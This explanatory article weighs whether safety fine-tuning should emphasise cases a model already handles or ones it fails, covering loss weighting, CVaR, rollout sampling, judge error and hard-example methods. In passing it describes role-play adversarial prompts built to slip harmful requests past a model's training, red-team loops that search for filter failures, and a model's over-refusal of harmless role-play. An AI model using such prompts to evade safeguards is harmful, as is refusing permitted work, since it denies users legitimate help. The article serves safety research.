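# Should safety training emphasize the cases a model already handles or the ones it fails?

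## The choice, and the kinds of training it arises in

Safety training is the stage of building a language model when developers teach it which requests to decline because they could lead to harm, and which to answer even though their wording looks alarming. The team has a list of cases and a fixed budget of computing time and labor. When training starts, the model already responds correctly and reliably to most of the cases (the handled cases). It gives a wrong or unsafe response to the rest, always or some of the time (the failed cases). The team must decide how much weight to give each case. If it doesn't, the weights will depend on the training method, because every method has a default weighting.

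In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 adversarial prompts, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical to get it past a model's training. They sampled 64 responses, or rollouts, to each prompt, and three automatic judges voted on whether each rollout was harmful. A prompt's failure rate is the share of its rollouts that a majority of the judges found harmful. The model never failed on 2,607 of the prompts, failed every time on 5, and failed sometimes on the other 2,388. On most of those 2,388 it failed infrequently. In the easier half of them, 39% of the prompts drew a harmful response exactly once in 64 attempts.

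### Loss, gradient and weight

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training compares the result with some standard, and the *loss* measures how badly the model did on a case. The *gradient* of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers were increased slightly. A training step moves all of these numbers slightly against the gradient to lower the loss.

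A *weight* is a factor that multiplies one case's contribution to a training step. A weight of 2 has the same effect on that step as listing the case twice, and a weight of 0 removes it, so choosing which cases to train on is a way of weighting them. Weights can also apply to single tokens within a response. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning as giving every target token a weight of 1, which token reweighting changes.

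### Five kinds of training

In **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT), developers collect good responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, which at each position equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that this loss treats every token in the demonstration as the only right continuation, even though most prompts have several good answers and each can be phrased in many ways.

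**Refusal tuning** is fine-tuning a model to decline harmful requests, commonly by SFT on such requests paired with refusals. The model itself can generate the target responses. For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of the model's harmless rollouts as the target. This excluded the 5 prompts on which the model always failed, because they had no harmless rollouts.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) has no fixed target. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) describes the usual three stages. Developers start with SFT. They then ask people to compare responses, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences as a score. Finally, the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting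 model.

**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) also trains on comparisons, but without a separate reward model. Each case is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as −log σ(m), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin m measures how much more strongly the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one than a frozen copy of the starting model does.

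In **adversarial training**, developers search for inputs on which the model does especially poorly, train on them, and search again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a filter meant to keep physical injury out of machine-written story continuations. Contractors wrote descriptions of injury that the filter failed to catch, the researchers retrained the filter on them, and the contractors then looked for failures in the new version.

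### Why equal weights are not neutral

Cross-entropy training favors the cases a model fails even when every case has a weight of 1, so equal weighting doesn't avoid the choice. The derivative of −log p with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, so a training step pushes that logit upward in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.01 where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.95, or 95 times as much, where it gives 0.05. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use this factor to sort training objectives by the tokens they emphasize.

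A large number of handled cases can offset some of that. Suppose a list has 1,000 cases with one-token answers, 980 of them handled at p = 0.99 and 20 failed at p = 0.05. The handled cases contribute 980 × 0.01 = 9.8 and the failed ones 20 × 0.95 = 19, so 2% of the list supplies about two-thirds of the total push. These totals count only pushes on the logits. The effect on the model's parameters also depends on whether the cases push in the same direction, and 980 similar cases may well add up better than 20 scattered ones.

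Some methods multiply each token's update by p, the probability the model assigns to that token, as a simple form of confidence-based down-weighting. The update then scales with p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and is the same at 0.01 as at 0.99. This partly undoes the plain loss's emphasis on low-probability tokens.

A low p also doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails the case. p is the probability of one token in one written response, whereas the failure rate comes from judging what the model produces. A model that always declines a request, but in different words from the demonstration, handles the case and can still have a high loss on it.

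DPO's loss has the same slope. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m has size 1 − σ(m), so the slope is more than half its maximum for a pair with a negative margin and almost zero for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

RLHF, by contrast, tends to emphasize the cases a model already handles, because in its usual form it learns only from responses the model samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples that response. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 64 attempts, only about one in 64 samples from that prompt allows a direct correction, and rarer failures are corrected even less often.

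### Hard, rare and high-stakes

People who argue for more attention to "edge cases" may mean different things by the term. A case is *hard* for a given model if the model often fails on it, *rare* if users seldom raise it, and *high-stakes* if a single failure does severe harm. A case can have any one of these properties without the other two.

- Hard only: a long role-play prompt whose actual request is harmless. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 20–22% of prompts like this in two test sets before Gupta and colleagues trained it any further. Role-play is an everyday use of chatbots, and a wrong refusal mostly costs the user some patience.
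- Rare only: a request to put a Victorian safety notice for lighthouse keepers into modern English. Hardly anyone will ask, the task is easy, and a poor rendering hurts nobody.
- High-stakes only: the question whether bleach can go in the same bucket as an ammonia cleaner. It is a common household question and a capable model reliably warns against it, but a wrong "yes" could put someone in hospital.

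Real cases usually mix the properties. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That share is small, but it amounts to 150,000 people for every hundred million weekly users. Whether such cases are hard depends on the form they take. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.3% of single requests that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. In multi-turn test conversations on the same subject, it responded appropriately only 60% of the time (±14 points), or 94% (±7 points) with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website.

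The failure rate on a difficult test does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to draw a bad response, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

The expected harm from a case is how often it arises, times how often the model fails on it, times how much damage a failure does. Cross-entropy roughly tracks the failure rate. It reflects how often a case arises only to the extent that the training set mirrors real use. Neither cross-entropy nor the DPO loss accounts for damage unless the team includes it through the weights or the choice of cases. In RLHF, the reward can account for damage if the reward model scores a serious failure much lower than a trivial one.

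Error rates also don't measure how much damage the errors do. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares open models by how quickly the number of errors falls as severity rises, using a scale borrowed from seismology. Ministral-14B and another model both erred on 58.6% of queries, but their fitted slopes differed by 0.47 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the ratio between their error counts grew about threefold with each step up in severity.

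### The average, the tail and CVaR

In an average, many small improvements can offset a few disasters. Liu and colleagues object that safety constraints that limit expected harm let very safe responses offset harmful ones. The *tail* is the small share of cases or outputs with the worst results. A standard way to measure it is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average result over the worst fraction α. For a list of N cases, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) estimates CVaR as the mean of the αN largest losses, with αN rounded up. This is the ordinary average when α = 1, and it approaches the single worst result as α shrinks toward 0.

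Take 100 cases, each with a harm score from 0 to 100. Before training, 95 of them score 4 and the other five score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. After training, the 95 score 2 and the other five score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80.

| Average harm over | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 cases (α = 1) | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| the worst 10 (α = 0.10) | 22 | 31 |
| the worst 5 (α = 0.05) | 40 | 60 |
| the worst 1 (α = 0.01) | 60 | 80 |

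The average has improved by about 16% while CVaR at 5% has risen by half.

CVaR can also serve as a training objective. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000. For losses L, CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (1/α) × the mean of max(L − t, 0).

In the example before training, with α = 0.05 and t = 4, the five bad cases exceed the threshold by a total of 180, or 1.8 per case over the whole list. Dividing by 0.05 gives 36, and adding back the 4 gives 40, as in the table. Cases below the threshold add nothing to the second term, and those above it are multiplied by 1/α, so training on CVaR at 5% gives the worst twentieth of the list 20 times the weight it has in the ordinary average and gives the rest no weight. Whether those are the cases that matter depends on what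 L measures. If L is cross-entropy, they are the cases the model finds hard, whether or not the stakes are high.

The possible responses to a single prompt also have a tail. Liu and colleagues build on a risk-averse form of RLHF that takes the CVaR over each prompt's responses and then averages across prompts. One prompt with terrible worst responses can therefore have little effect on the average when hundreds of other prompts are well-behaved.

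Even failures this rare matter when language models answer enough queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query them billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a million responses occurs a thousand times.

### The case for each emphasis

The argument for emphasizing failures is that the model still has something to learn from them. On a prompt the model never gets wrong, more training can at best preserve that performance, and effort spent on the 2,607 prompts that Llama already handled leaves less for the others. Ziegler and colleagues observe that some failures never come up in ordinary training and so stay uncorrected by default. Where one failure could be catastrophic, good average performance is little reassurance. This reasoning leads to hard-example mining, which selects or up-weights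 the cases with the highest current loss or failure rate.

However, bad training examples are also concentrated among the failures. Some are mislabeled, so the model's correct answer counts as a failure. Others may be too hard for the model to learn. Gao and colleagues found that the most difficult preference pairs made DPO-trained models worse. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% did not help, which suggests that mislabeling was not the main cause. They measured average win rate on general instructions, so the finding does not establish how those pairs would affect rare harms. Training on failures can also teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model can fit a training set of harmful requests framed as role-play by learning to refuse any role-play. Self-paced learning tries to avoid these problems by training first, or only, on cases whose loss is below a threshold, which may rise over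 time.

Further training can also make a model fail cases it used to handle. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model only on ordinary harmless prompts, as a control, its rate of harmful responses to a set of plainly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%.

Both arguments often start from the same number, p. Xie and colleagues note that a small p can mean either that the label is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge fine-tuning is supposed to supply. Giving low-p examples less weight therefore reduces the influence of both mislabeled examples and examples that teach missing knowledge, while giving them more weight increases the influence of both.

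## Scoring the cases and deciding which failures can be learned

To treat failed cases differently from handled ones, a team has to score every case. It then has to check whether each case that scores badly has a wrong label or depends on knowledge the model lacks.

### Two ways to score a case

One family of scores uses the model's loss on a reference answer or the probability the model gives that answer. This takes a single pass over the text, with no sampling and no judge, so a team can score a large dataset with little compute and rescore it during training. But the result depends on the wording of the reference, and an average over a long answer can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose the model gives the first token of a 60-token refusal a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 59 tokens 0.99, because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun.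 The average loss is 0.06, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.94, so the case looks handled even though the model starts this refusal only one time in twenty.

The other family samples K rollouts from the model for each prompt and scores the prompt by the share that fail. Gupta and colleagues used K = 64. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, scored reasoning problems by the share of correct answers, with 5 rollouts for each grade-school math problem and 10 for each puzzle about tracking swapped objects. These scores don't depend on the wording of a reference, but they take much more work because 5,000 prompts at 64 rollouts each produce 320,000 responses to generate and judge.

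A failure rate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran the same safety prompts 100 times each through a small Google model. About 7.6% of responses failed at temperature 1, and 5.5% still failed at temperature 0.

Gupta and colleagues suggest adding the severity and variety of the harmful responses to their score, because a mild insult and a usable poison recipe count equally toward the failure rate.

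Both kinds of score depend on the model as well as the case. Of the 5,000 prompts Gupta and colleagues tested on Llama models, the 3B model never failed on 2,504 and the 8B model never failed on 2,607. Among the prompts each model sometimes failed, the hardest half started at a failure rate of about 12.5% for the 3B model and 9.4% for the 8B. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines difficulty relative to a model, and its measure can score a whole dataset as well as a single case. Scores made before training also go out of date, because training changes the model.

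### How many rollouts are enough

If a model fails on a prompt with probability q, the chance that K independent rollouts contain no failure is (1 − q)^K. With 64 rollouts, a prompt that the model fails 1% of the time will look safe about 53% of the time (0.99^64 ≈ 0.53).

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when none of K rollouts fail. The usual 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), the highest true failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. It is about 4.6% for 64 clean rollouts and approximately 3/K for large K.

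| Rollouts, none of them a failure | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance that a prompt with a true rate of 1% looks this clean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

The team learns little more from a single failure in 64, which is compatible with true rates from about 0.04% to 8.4%. Whether a prompt never fails or fails once is therefore partly luck. Of 1,000 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, about 526 would be counted as handled and might get no further training, though they are no safer than the other 474.

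Broadwater compared shallow and deep sampling on four models. With three samples per prompt, 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With 20 to 100 samples, models that had looked about equally safe differed by up to a factor of two. Most estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples, which is enough to estimate failure rates of several percent but not a rate of 1%.

Broadwater also concludes that shallow testing underestimates the failure rate. More precisely, it underestimates the number of prompts on which the model can fail, since the expected share of failing rollouts is the same whether a team takes three or three hundred. That number matters a great deal for high-stakes prompts, so it makes sense to spend more of the rollouts on them than on the rest of the list. Estimating very small rates, such as one in a million, requires other methods.

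### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and a judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 rollouts, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900. About ten of every eleven flags are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one.

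A majority vote among several judges reduces false flags. If three judges each had a 1% false-alarm rate and erred independently, at least two would wrongly flag the same response in about 0.03% of harmless cases, leaving about 30 false flags instead of 999. Real judges make some of the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues chose three judges with different templates to limit this, but all three read the same long role-play prompts, and more than one could wrongly flag a violent story that contained no usable instructions.

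The lowest nonzero scores are the least reliable. Even if the vote wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless responses, about 6% of prompts that never produce a harmful response would get at least one flag in 64 rollouts. That would be up to about 300 in a list of 5,000, and Gupta and colleagues had only about 465 prompts with exactly one flag. High scores are more reliable. If errors were independent and the vote wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, only about one in 20,000 safe prompts would get six or more flags. But a prompt that the judge consistently misreads can get a high score without any real failures.

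Dropping all the low-scoring prompts would remove most of the false flags, but also the real failures that happen rarely, some of which may be high-stakes. For such prompts, it is worth having a person read the flagged responses before deciding whether to drop them. If the judge instead overlooks harmful responses, the prompt counts as handled and nobody looks at it again.

### Four kinds of failed case

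Even an accurate score doesn't show why a model fails. A model can fail for at least four reasons, and giving the failed cases extra weight in training is a good remedy for only one of them.

| Kind | Example | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable now | A role-play prompt that draws a harmful answer in 12 of 64 rollouts | Some rollouts are already right, or training on similar cases improves the result | Train on it, with extra weight if needed |
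| Mislabeled | A bath-bomb recipe that the dataset lists as a request for explosives | Reviewers who can't see the label agree on a different one | Correct the label or the judge, then score the case again |
| Beyond the model's capacity | A question about two medicines whose interaction the model doesn't know | Reviewers agree on the answer, but the model keeps failing after training on similar cases, while a stronger model succeeds | Teach the missing knowledge, or train the model to say that it doesn't know and refer the user elsewhere |
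| Ambiguous | A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, with no sign of who is asking | Informed reviewers still disagree | Write a rule, add context, or accept more than one answer |

Weighting a mislabeled case more heavily makes the model learn the wrong label faster. Extra weight on a case beyond the model's capacity takes training away from other cases and may push the model to guess.

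Gupta and colleagues counted a prompt as learnable if the model failed on it sometimes but not always. They left out five prompts on which every rollout failed, which are the ones where the model is least safe. The model may still be able to learn from such prompts, because by the arithmetic above, 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 4.6%. For these five, they suggest having a stronger model write a safe response and the target model rewrite it in its own words.

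### Methods for finding the learnable failures

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model to tell learnable failures from the rest. They set aside part of the data, called the holdout set, and train a small model on that part alone. Each remaining case then gets the score

reducible loss = current model's loss − holdout model's loss.

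A handled case has a low current loss, so its score is low. A mislabeled case has a high loss under both models, because nothing in the holdout set helps to predict a wrong label. With a current loss of 4.0 and a holdout loss of 3.8, it scores 0.2. An ordinary failed case with losses of 3.0 and 0.5 scores 2.5, and its low holdout loss shows that it can be learned from similar data. Selecting by current loss alone would pick the mislabeled case first.

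At each step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch and trained on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after randomly changing 10% of the labels. Final accuracy was 91% with their method, 85% with random selection, and 28% when they selected the images with the highest loss. On a million clothing images from the web, their method needed about 18 times fewer steps than random selection, and its final accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher.

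Selecting by reducible loss can underrepresent rare cases. In another test, Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images from 20 classes and only 6% of the images from 80 others. Selecting by loss picked more images from the rare classes than random selection did, while selecting by reducible loss picked somewhat fewer. Reducible loss is designed to lower the average loss on the holdout set, where rare classes hardly appear, so the holdout model does badly on them and they look unlearnable. Mindermann and colleagues suggest building the holdout set so that every group counts. A safety team could do this by including many high-stakes cases, even if users rarely raise them.

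The method in *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) needs no holdout model. It trains a model on the whole dataset for several passes and records the probability the model gives the labeled answer after each one. The mean of these probabilities is the case's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. A case that goes 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 is easy to learn, and one that goes 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 is hard to learn. The paper calls a case that goes 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 "ambiguous" because the probability varies widely between passes. People may still find its answer clear, so it may well be learnable.

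Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and trained again to see how labeling errors affect confidence. Confidence fell on the altered cases. They then used confidence to pick out suspected errors in the original data, and two of the researchers relabeled 100 cases without seeing the existing labels. They found that 67% of the suspects were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the other cases. Low confidence is therefore a good way to choose cases for review but a poor reason to delete them, since a third of the suspects were fine.

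They also trained new models on only a third of WinoGrande. The most variable third gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set. On a separately built test, it beat even the full set, 87.6% to 86.0%. The hardest third to learn also beat the random third on both tests, even though errors collect there. But a small training set made up only of difficult cases can fail. When they trained on only the most variable 17%, accuracy stayed at chance. Replacing a tenth of those cases with easy ones fixed this.

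The method needs several passes over the data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass, which would leave no variability to measure, so a safety team that trains the same way may have to run extra training to draw the map.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used the same maps to explain a failure of active learning. Active-learning methods choose which unlabeled examples people should label next. The researchers tried eight methods with five models on four sets of questions about images, and found little or no advantage over random choice. In these datasets, 25–30% of the examples had both low confidence and low variability. Few were labeling errors. Some questions required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts, and others had several correct answers. The methods kept choosing these questions because the models were unsure about them,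 but the models kept failing to learn them.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly questions of this sort, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. They needed labels for the whole pool to decide what to remove, so a team still choosing what to label could not do the same. In safety training, removing these questions would also leave the model failing on questions that users still ask. It is better to keep them in a separate list and test each new model on them, because later models may be able to handle them. Many models in 2021 could not read a sign in a photograph, for example, which is now routine.

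### Plentiful data and scarce data

Once the team has removed the bad labels and the cases the model cannot learn, the best emphasis depends on how much data is left. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked this out for a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples far from the boundary are easy and examples close to it are hard. They found that keeping the hard examples works best when there is plenty of data, while keeping the easy ones works best when there is little.

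Easy examples are enough to show roughly where the boundary runs, but placing it exactly takes hard ones. A model trained on only a few close calls can fit them all and still get the boundary's general direction wrong, so easy examples are more useful when data is scarce. Once there is enough data to determine the direction, more easy examples add almost nothing, and hard ones become more useful. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in an image network trained on CIFAR-10.

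They also fine-tuned a network already trained on a much larger image collection, and found that using 10% of CIFAR-10 could work as well as using all of it. Safety training also starts from a pretrained model, so a few thousand prompts may count as plentiful data, though this is a guess based on image data.

Their result depends on a good difficulty score. In the linear model, if the scoring direction is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further gain, however much data there was to begin with. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Every score they tried on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, also worsened the imbalance between classes, and accuracy suffered until they restored some balance. In safety training, a list of the "hardest" cases could similarly include almost none about some type of harm. Setting a minimum number of cases for each type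 would prevent this.

Later theory also considers label quality. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, show that with plentiful data and an accurate difficulty score, keeping hard examples is best if the labels are good, and keeping easy ones is best if the labels are poor. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves a more extreme result for a linear classifier with N input dimensions and a far larger number P of examples. If both the labels and the difficulty score are perfect, it is best to keep only the 2N hardest examples, which is 80 out of 40,000 when there are 40 dimensions. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). When data is scarce, keeping the easiest examples helps if the difficulty score is very accurate, but with a less accurate score it is best to use everything. These theorems weight all errors equally,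 so they don't cover cases where one error is much worse than another.

### Tests on language models

Recent experiments mostly favor hard examples. Pikus and colleagues trained models on a tenth of a grade-school math dataset with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34.2 points, a random tenth by 29.5 and the easiest tenth by 3.5. Choosing easy problems instead of random ones therefore lost 26 points, while choosing hard ones gained less than five. On object-tracking puzzles, hard examples beat random ones by a wider margin of 15 points.

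Pikus and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that GRPO provides no learning signal from a prompt when every rollout gets the same reward. On the math problems, the rewards differed in 34% of training steps with the hardest tenth and in 4% with the easiest. A problem could rank among the hardest without being impossible for the model, because they scored difficulty with five rollouts, and five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. They also report better results on a much harder competition test, but it had 15 questions, and the difference from the untrained model was one question.

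*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) covers translation with required technical terms. With the same amount of training data, accuracy on the terms was 78.7% with only easy examples and 89.9% with only hard ones. Both groups had passed the same quality filters, so this is close to a test of difficulty alone. A mixture with one quarter hard examples achieved 71% of the gain. For German, a mixture with three quarters hard examples did slightly better than the all-hard set.

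A program can check a math answer against a known result, but deciding whether a response is harmful often takes judgment. Safety data will therefore contain more doubtful labels than math data, so the advantage of hard examples may be smaller in safety training.

These tests also measure averages, which can make a small training set look sufficient even when a larger one would do much better on the hardest cases. Dohmatob and colleagues compared published results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. After training on 1,000 difficult problems carefully chosen from a pool of 59,000, the model solved 56.7% of the 2024 questions, against 53.3% after training on the full pool. On the hardest AIME questions alone, models trained on a different set of 1,000 examples scored 28.4%, and those trained on a million scored 64.9%. The figures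 come from separate studies with different data and scoring, and the trend isn't smooth, since models trained on 114,000 examples did worse on the hardest questions than those trained on 10,000.

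## Giving more weight to the cases a model gets wrong

Once a team has scored its cases and dealt with the bad labels, it can give the remaining failures even more weight than plain cross-entropy does. The main methods for doing this come from image recognition and text classification, where each solved a particular problem. How well a method suits safety training depends on how closely the safety problem resembles the one it originally solved.

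### Boosting

Researchers developed boosting in the 1990s to combine many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, all examples start with equal weight. After each round, the algorithm raises the weights of the examples the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the rest, so that the two groups have equal total weight. If the misclassified examples held 10% of the total weight, the weight of each one grows ninefold relative to that of each correctly classified example. If this happens in each of the first three rounds, an example that all three classifiers get wrong ends up with 729 times the weight of one they all get right. The final answer is a weighted vote among all the classifiers.

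In boosting, the early classifiers still vote, which protects the cases they already get right. Reweighting a single network doesn't protect those cases, because the same parameters have to serve every case. Boosting is also sensitive to wrong labels. When an example is mislabeled, good classifiers keep predicting a different label, so boosting keeps multiplying the example's weight.

### Online hard-example mining

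An object detector checks thousands of regions in a photograph for objects such as cars and chairs, but nearly all of the regions are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports up to 100,000 background regions per object for older detectors and about 70 for newer ones. Since the 1990s, developers had trained a detector, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. Adversarial training follows the same loop, sometimes with extra weight on the new failures. The loop was too slow for neural-network detectors, which need hundreds of thousands of small training steps, because training would have to pause during each search for false alarms.

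Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside the training step:

1. Take two photographs, with about 4,000 regions between them, and compute the current loss on every region.
2. Where regions overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss.
3. Train on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss and ignore the others.

On a standard test with 20 object classes, this raised the average detection score from 67.2 to 69.9 out of 100, but each training step took about 75% longer. Training on much larger batches that included easy regions reached only 68.7.

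The three classes that had scored lowest also improved. Potted plants rose 6.5 points from 33.4, bottles 8.7 from 37.8, and chairs 5.7 from 42.2. Two classes got worse, airplanes by 3.4 points and sofas by 2.5.

The second step also matters for safety data, because lists of adversarial prompts often contain many variants of one template. If the model fails on that template, the variants could fill the whole selection.

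Shrivastava and colleagues argue that their method cannot neglect a class for long, because the loss on that class would rise until the method selected it again. This correction only works if training keeps rescoring every case. A safety team that scores its prompts once, with 64 rollouts each, and then trains only on the failures would not notice if the model got worse at cases it used to handle.

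### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on faster detectors that check about 100,000 locations in each image, of which only a few contain objects. The loss on an easy background location is small, but 100,000 small losses can outweigh the few large ones. Their solution was to keep every example and multiply its cross-entropy loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

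focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p.

With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, it is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy at p = 0.9, 4 times smaller at p = 0.5 and almost unchanged near p = 0. Some reinforcement-learning methods use a similar factor based on a prompt's success rate.

On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, cross-entropy with fixed class weights scored 31.1 at best. Focal loss scored 34.0 with γ = 2 but only 32.2 with γ = 5, so too much emphasis on hard examples can reduce the gain. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while the best of several versions of hard-example mining scored 32.8 and the worst 24.0. In this setting, giving easy examples very little weight worked better than dropping them.

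Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors because they may be outliers. Focal loss therefore suits data in which a large error usually means the model has something to learn. That assumption is reasonable for carefully labeled photographs but riskier for prompts labeled by three automatic judges.

### One batch under two losses

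Consider a batch of 1,000 examples with one-token answers. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 900 of them, 0.7 on 90, 0.2 on 9 and 0.01 on the last one. Under cross-entropy, each example pushes the correct answer's logit upward by 1 − p. Under focal loss, the derivative that Lin and colleagues give has size

(1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γ p ln p).

For γ = 2 and p = 0.2, the push is 0.64 × (0.8 + 0.4 × 1.609) = 0.924. The table gives the push per example and each group's share of the batch total, which is the push per example times the number of examples in the group, divided by that total.

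| Examples | p | Cross-entropy, each | All | Share | Focal loss, each | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.0 | 20% | 0.000003 | 0.003 | 0.02% |
| 90 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 27.0 | 61% | 0.072 | 6.47 | 41% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 7.2 | 16% | 0.924 | 8.32 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.2% | 1.061 | 1.06 | 6.7% |
| Total | | | 44.2 | | | 15.9 | |

Focal loss hardly changes the push from the failed examples. Their share of the total push rises because the total falls by almost two-thirds, mainly because the push from the 90 examples in the middle drops by three-quarters. Unless the team also raises the learning rate, the main effect is that the model trains less on everything else.

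Those 90 examples may deserve more attention than focal loss gives them. If the model samples its answer, it gets each example wrong with probability 1 − p, which is also the size of the cross-entropy push. Each group's share of the cross-entropy push therefore equals its share of the expected failures. In one pass through the list, the expected number of failures is 27 on the 90 middle examples and about 7 on the nine harder ones. If all the examples are equally common and equally harmful, cross-entropy already distributes its push in proportion to the harm. Focal loss gives more than half of its push to nine examples that cause about a sixth of the harm. That makes sense if failures on those nine are more harmful, if similar cases are more common in use than in the training set, or if the extra push also improves the model on other cases.

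If the last example is mislabeled, the model was right to give its label a probability of only 0.01, and the example pushes the model in the wrong direction. It supplies 2.2% of the total push under cross-entropy and 6.7% under focal loss. Its share grows as the model learns the other examples. If training raises the 90 middle examples to p = 0.95 and the nine harder ones to 0.7, while the mislabeled one stays at 0.01, the mislabeled one supplies 5.8% of the push under cross-entropy and 61% under focal loss. Training on only the ten hardest examples with cross-entropy would give it 12% at the start and 27% at the later stage.

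The mislabeled example's gradient is about the same size under either loss. But under focal loss, the correctly labeled examples do much less to counteract it, and raising the learning rate to speed up learning on them would also strengthen the mislabeled example's effect. If the label were correct and the case high-stakes, the same numbers would favor focal loss. The loss is the same whether or not the label is correct, so the team has to check the label before giving the example more weight.

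### Training on the worst group

A team can reduce its dependence on single labels by weighting whole groups of cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop models from learning shortcuts that work on most of the training data. Their Waterbirds dataset contains 4,795 training images of birds, with most waterbirds shown on water and most landbirds on land. A model can do well on average by using the background but fail on waterbirds on land, which appear in only 56 of the images.

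Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It gives every group a weight. At each update, it multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If one group's loss stays at 1.5 and another's at 0.5, with η = 0.01, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, after 500 updates.

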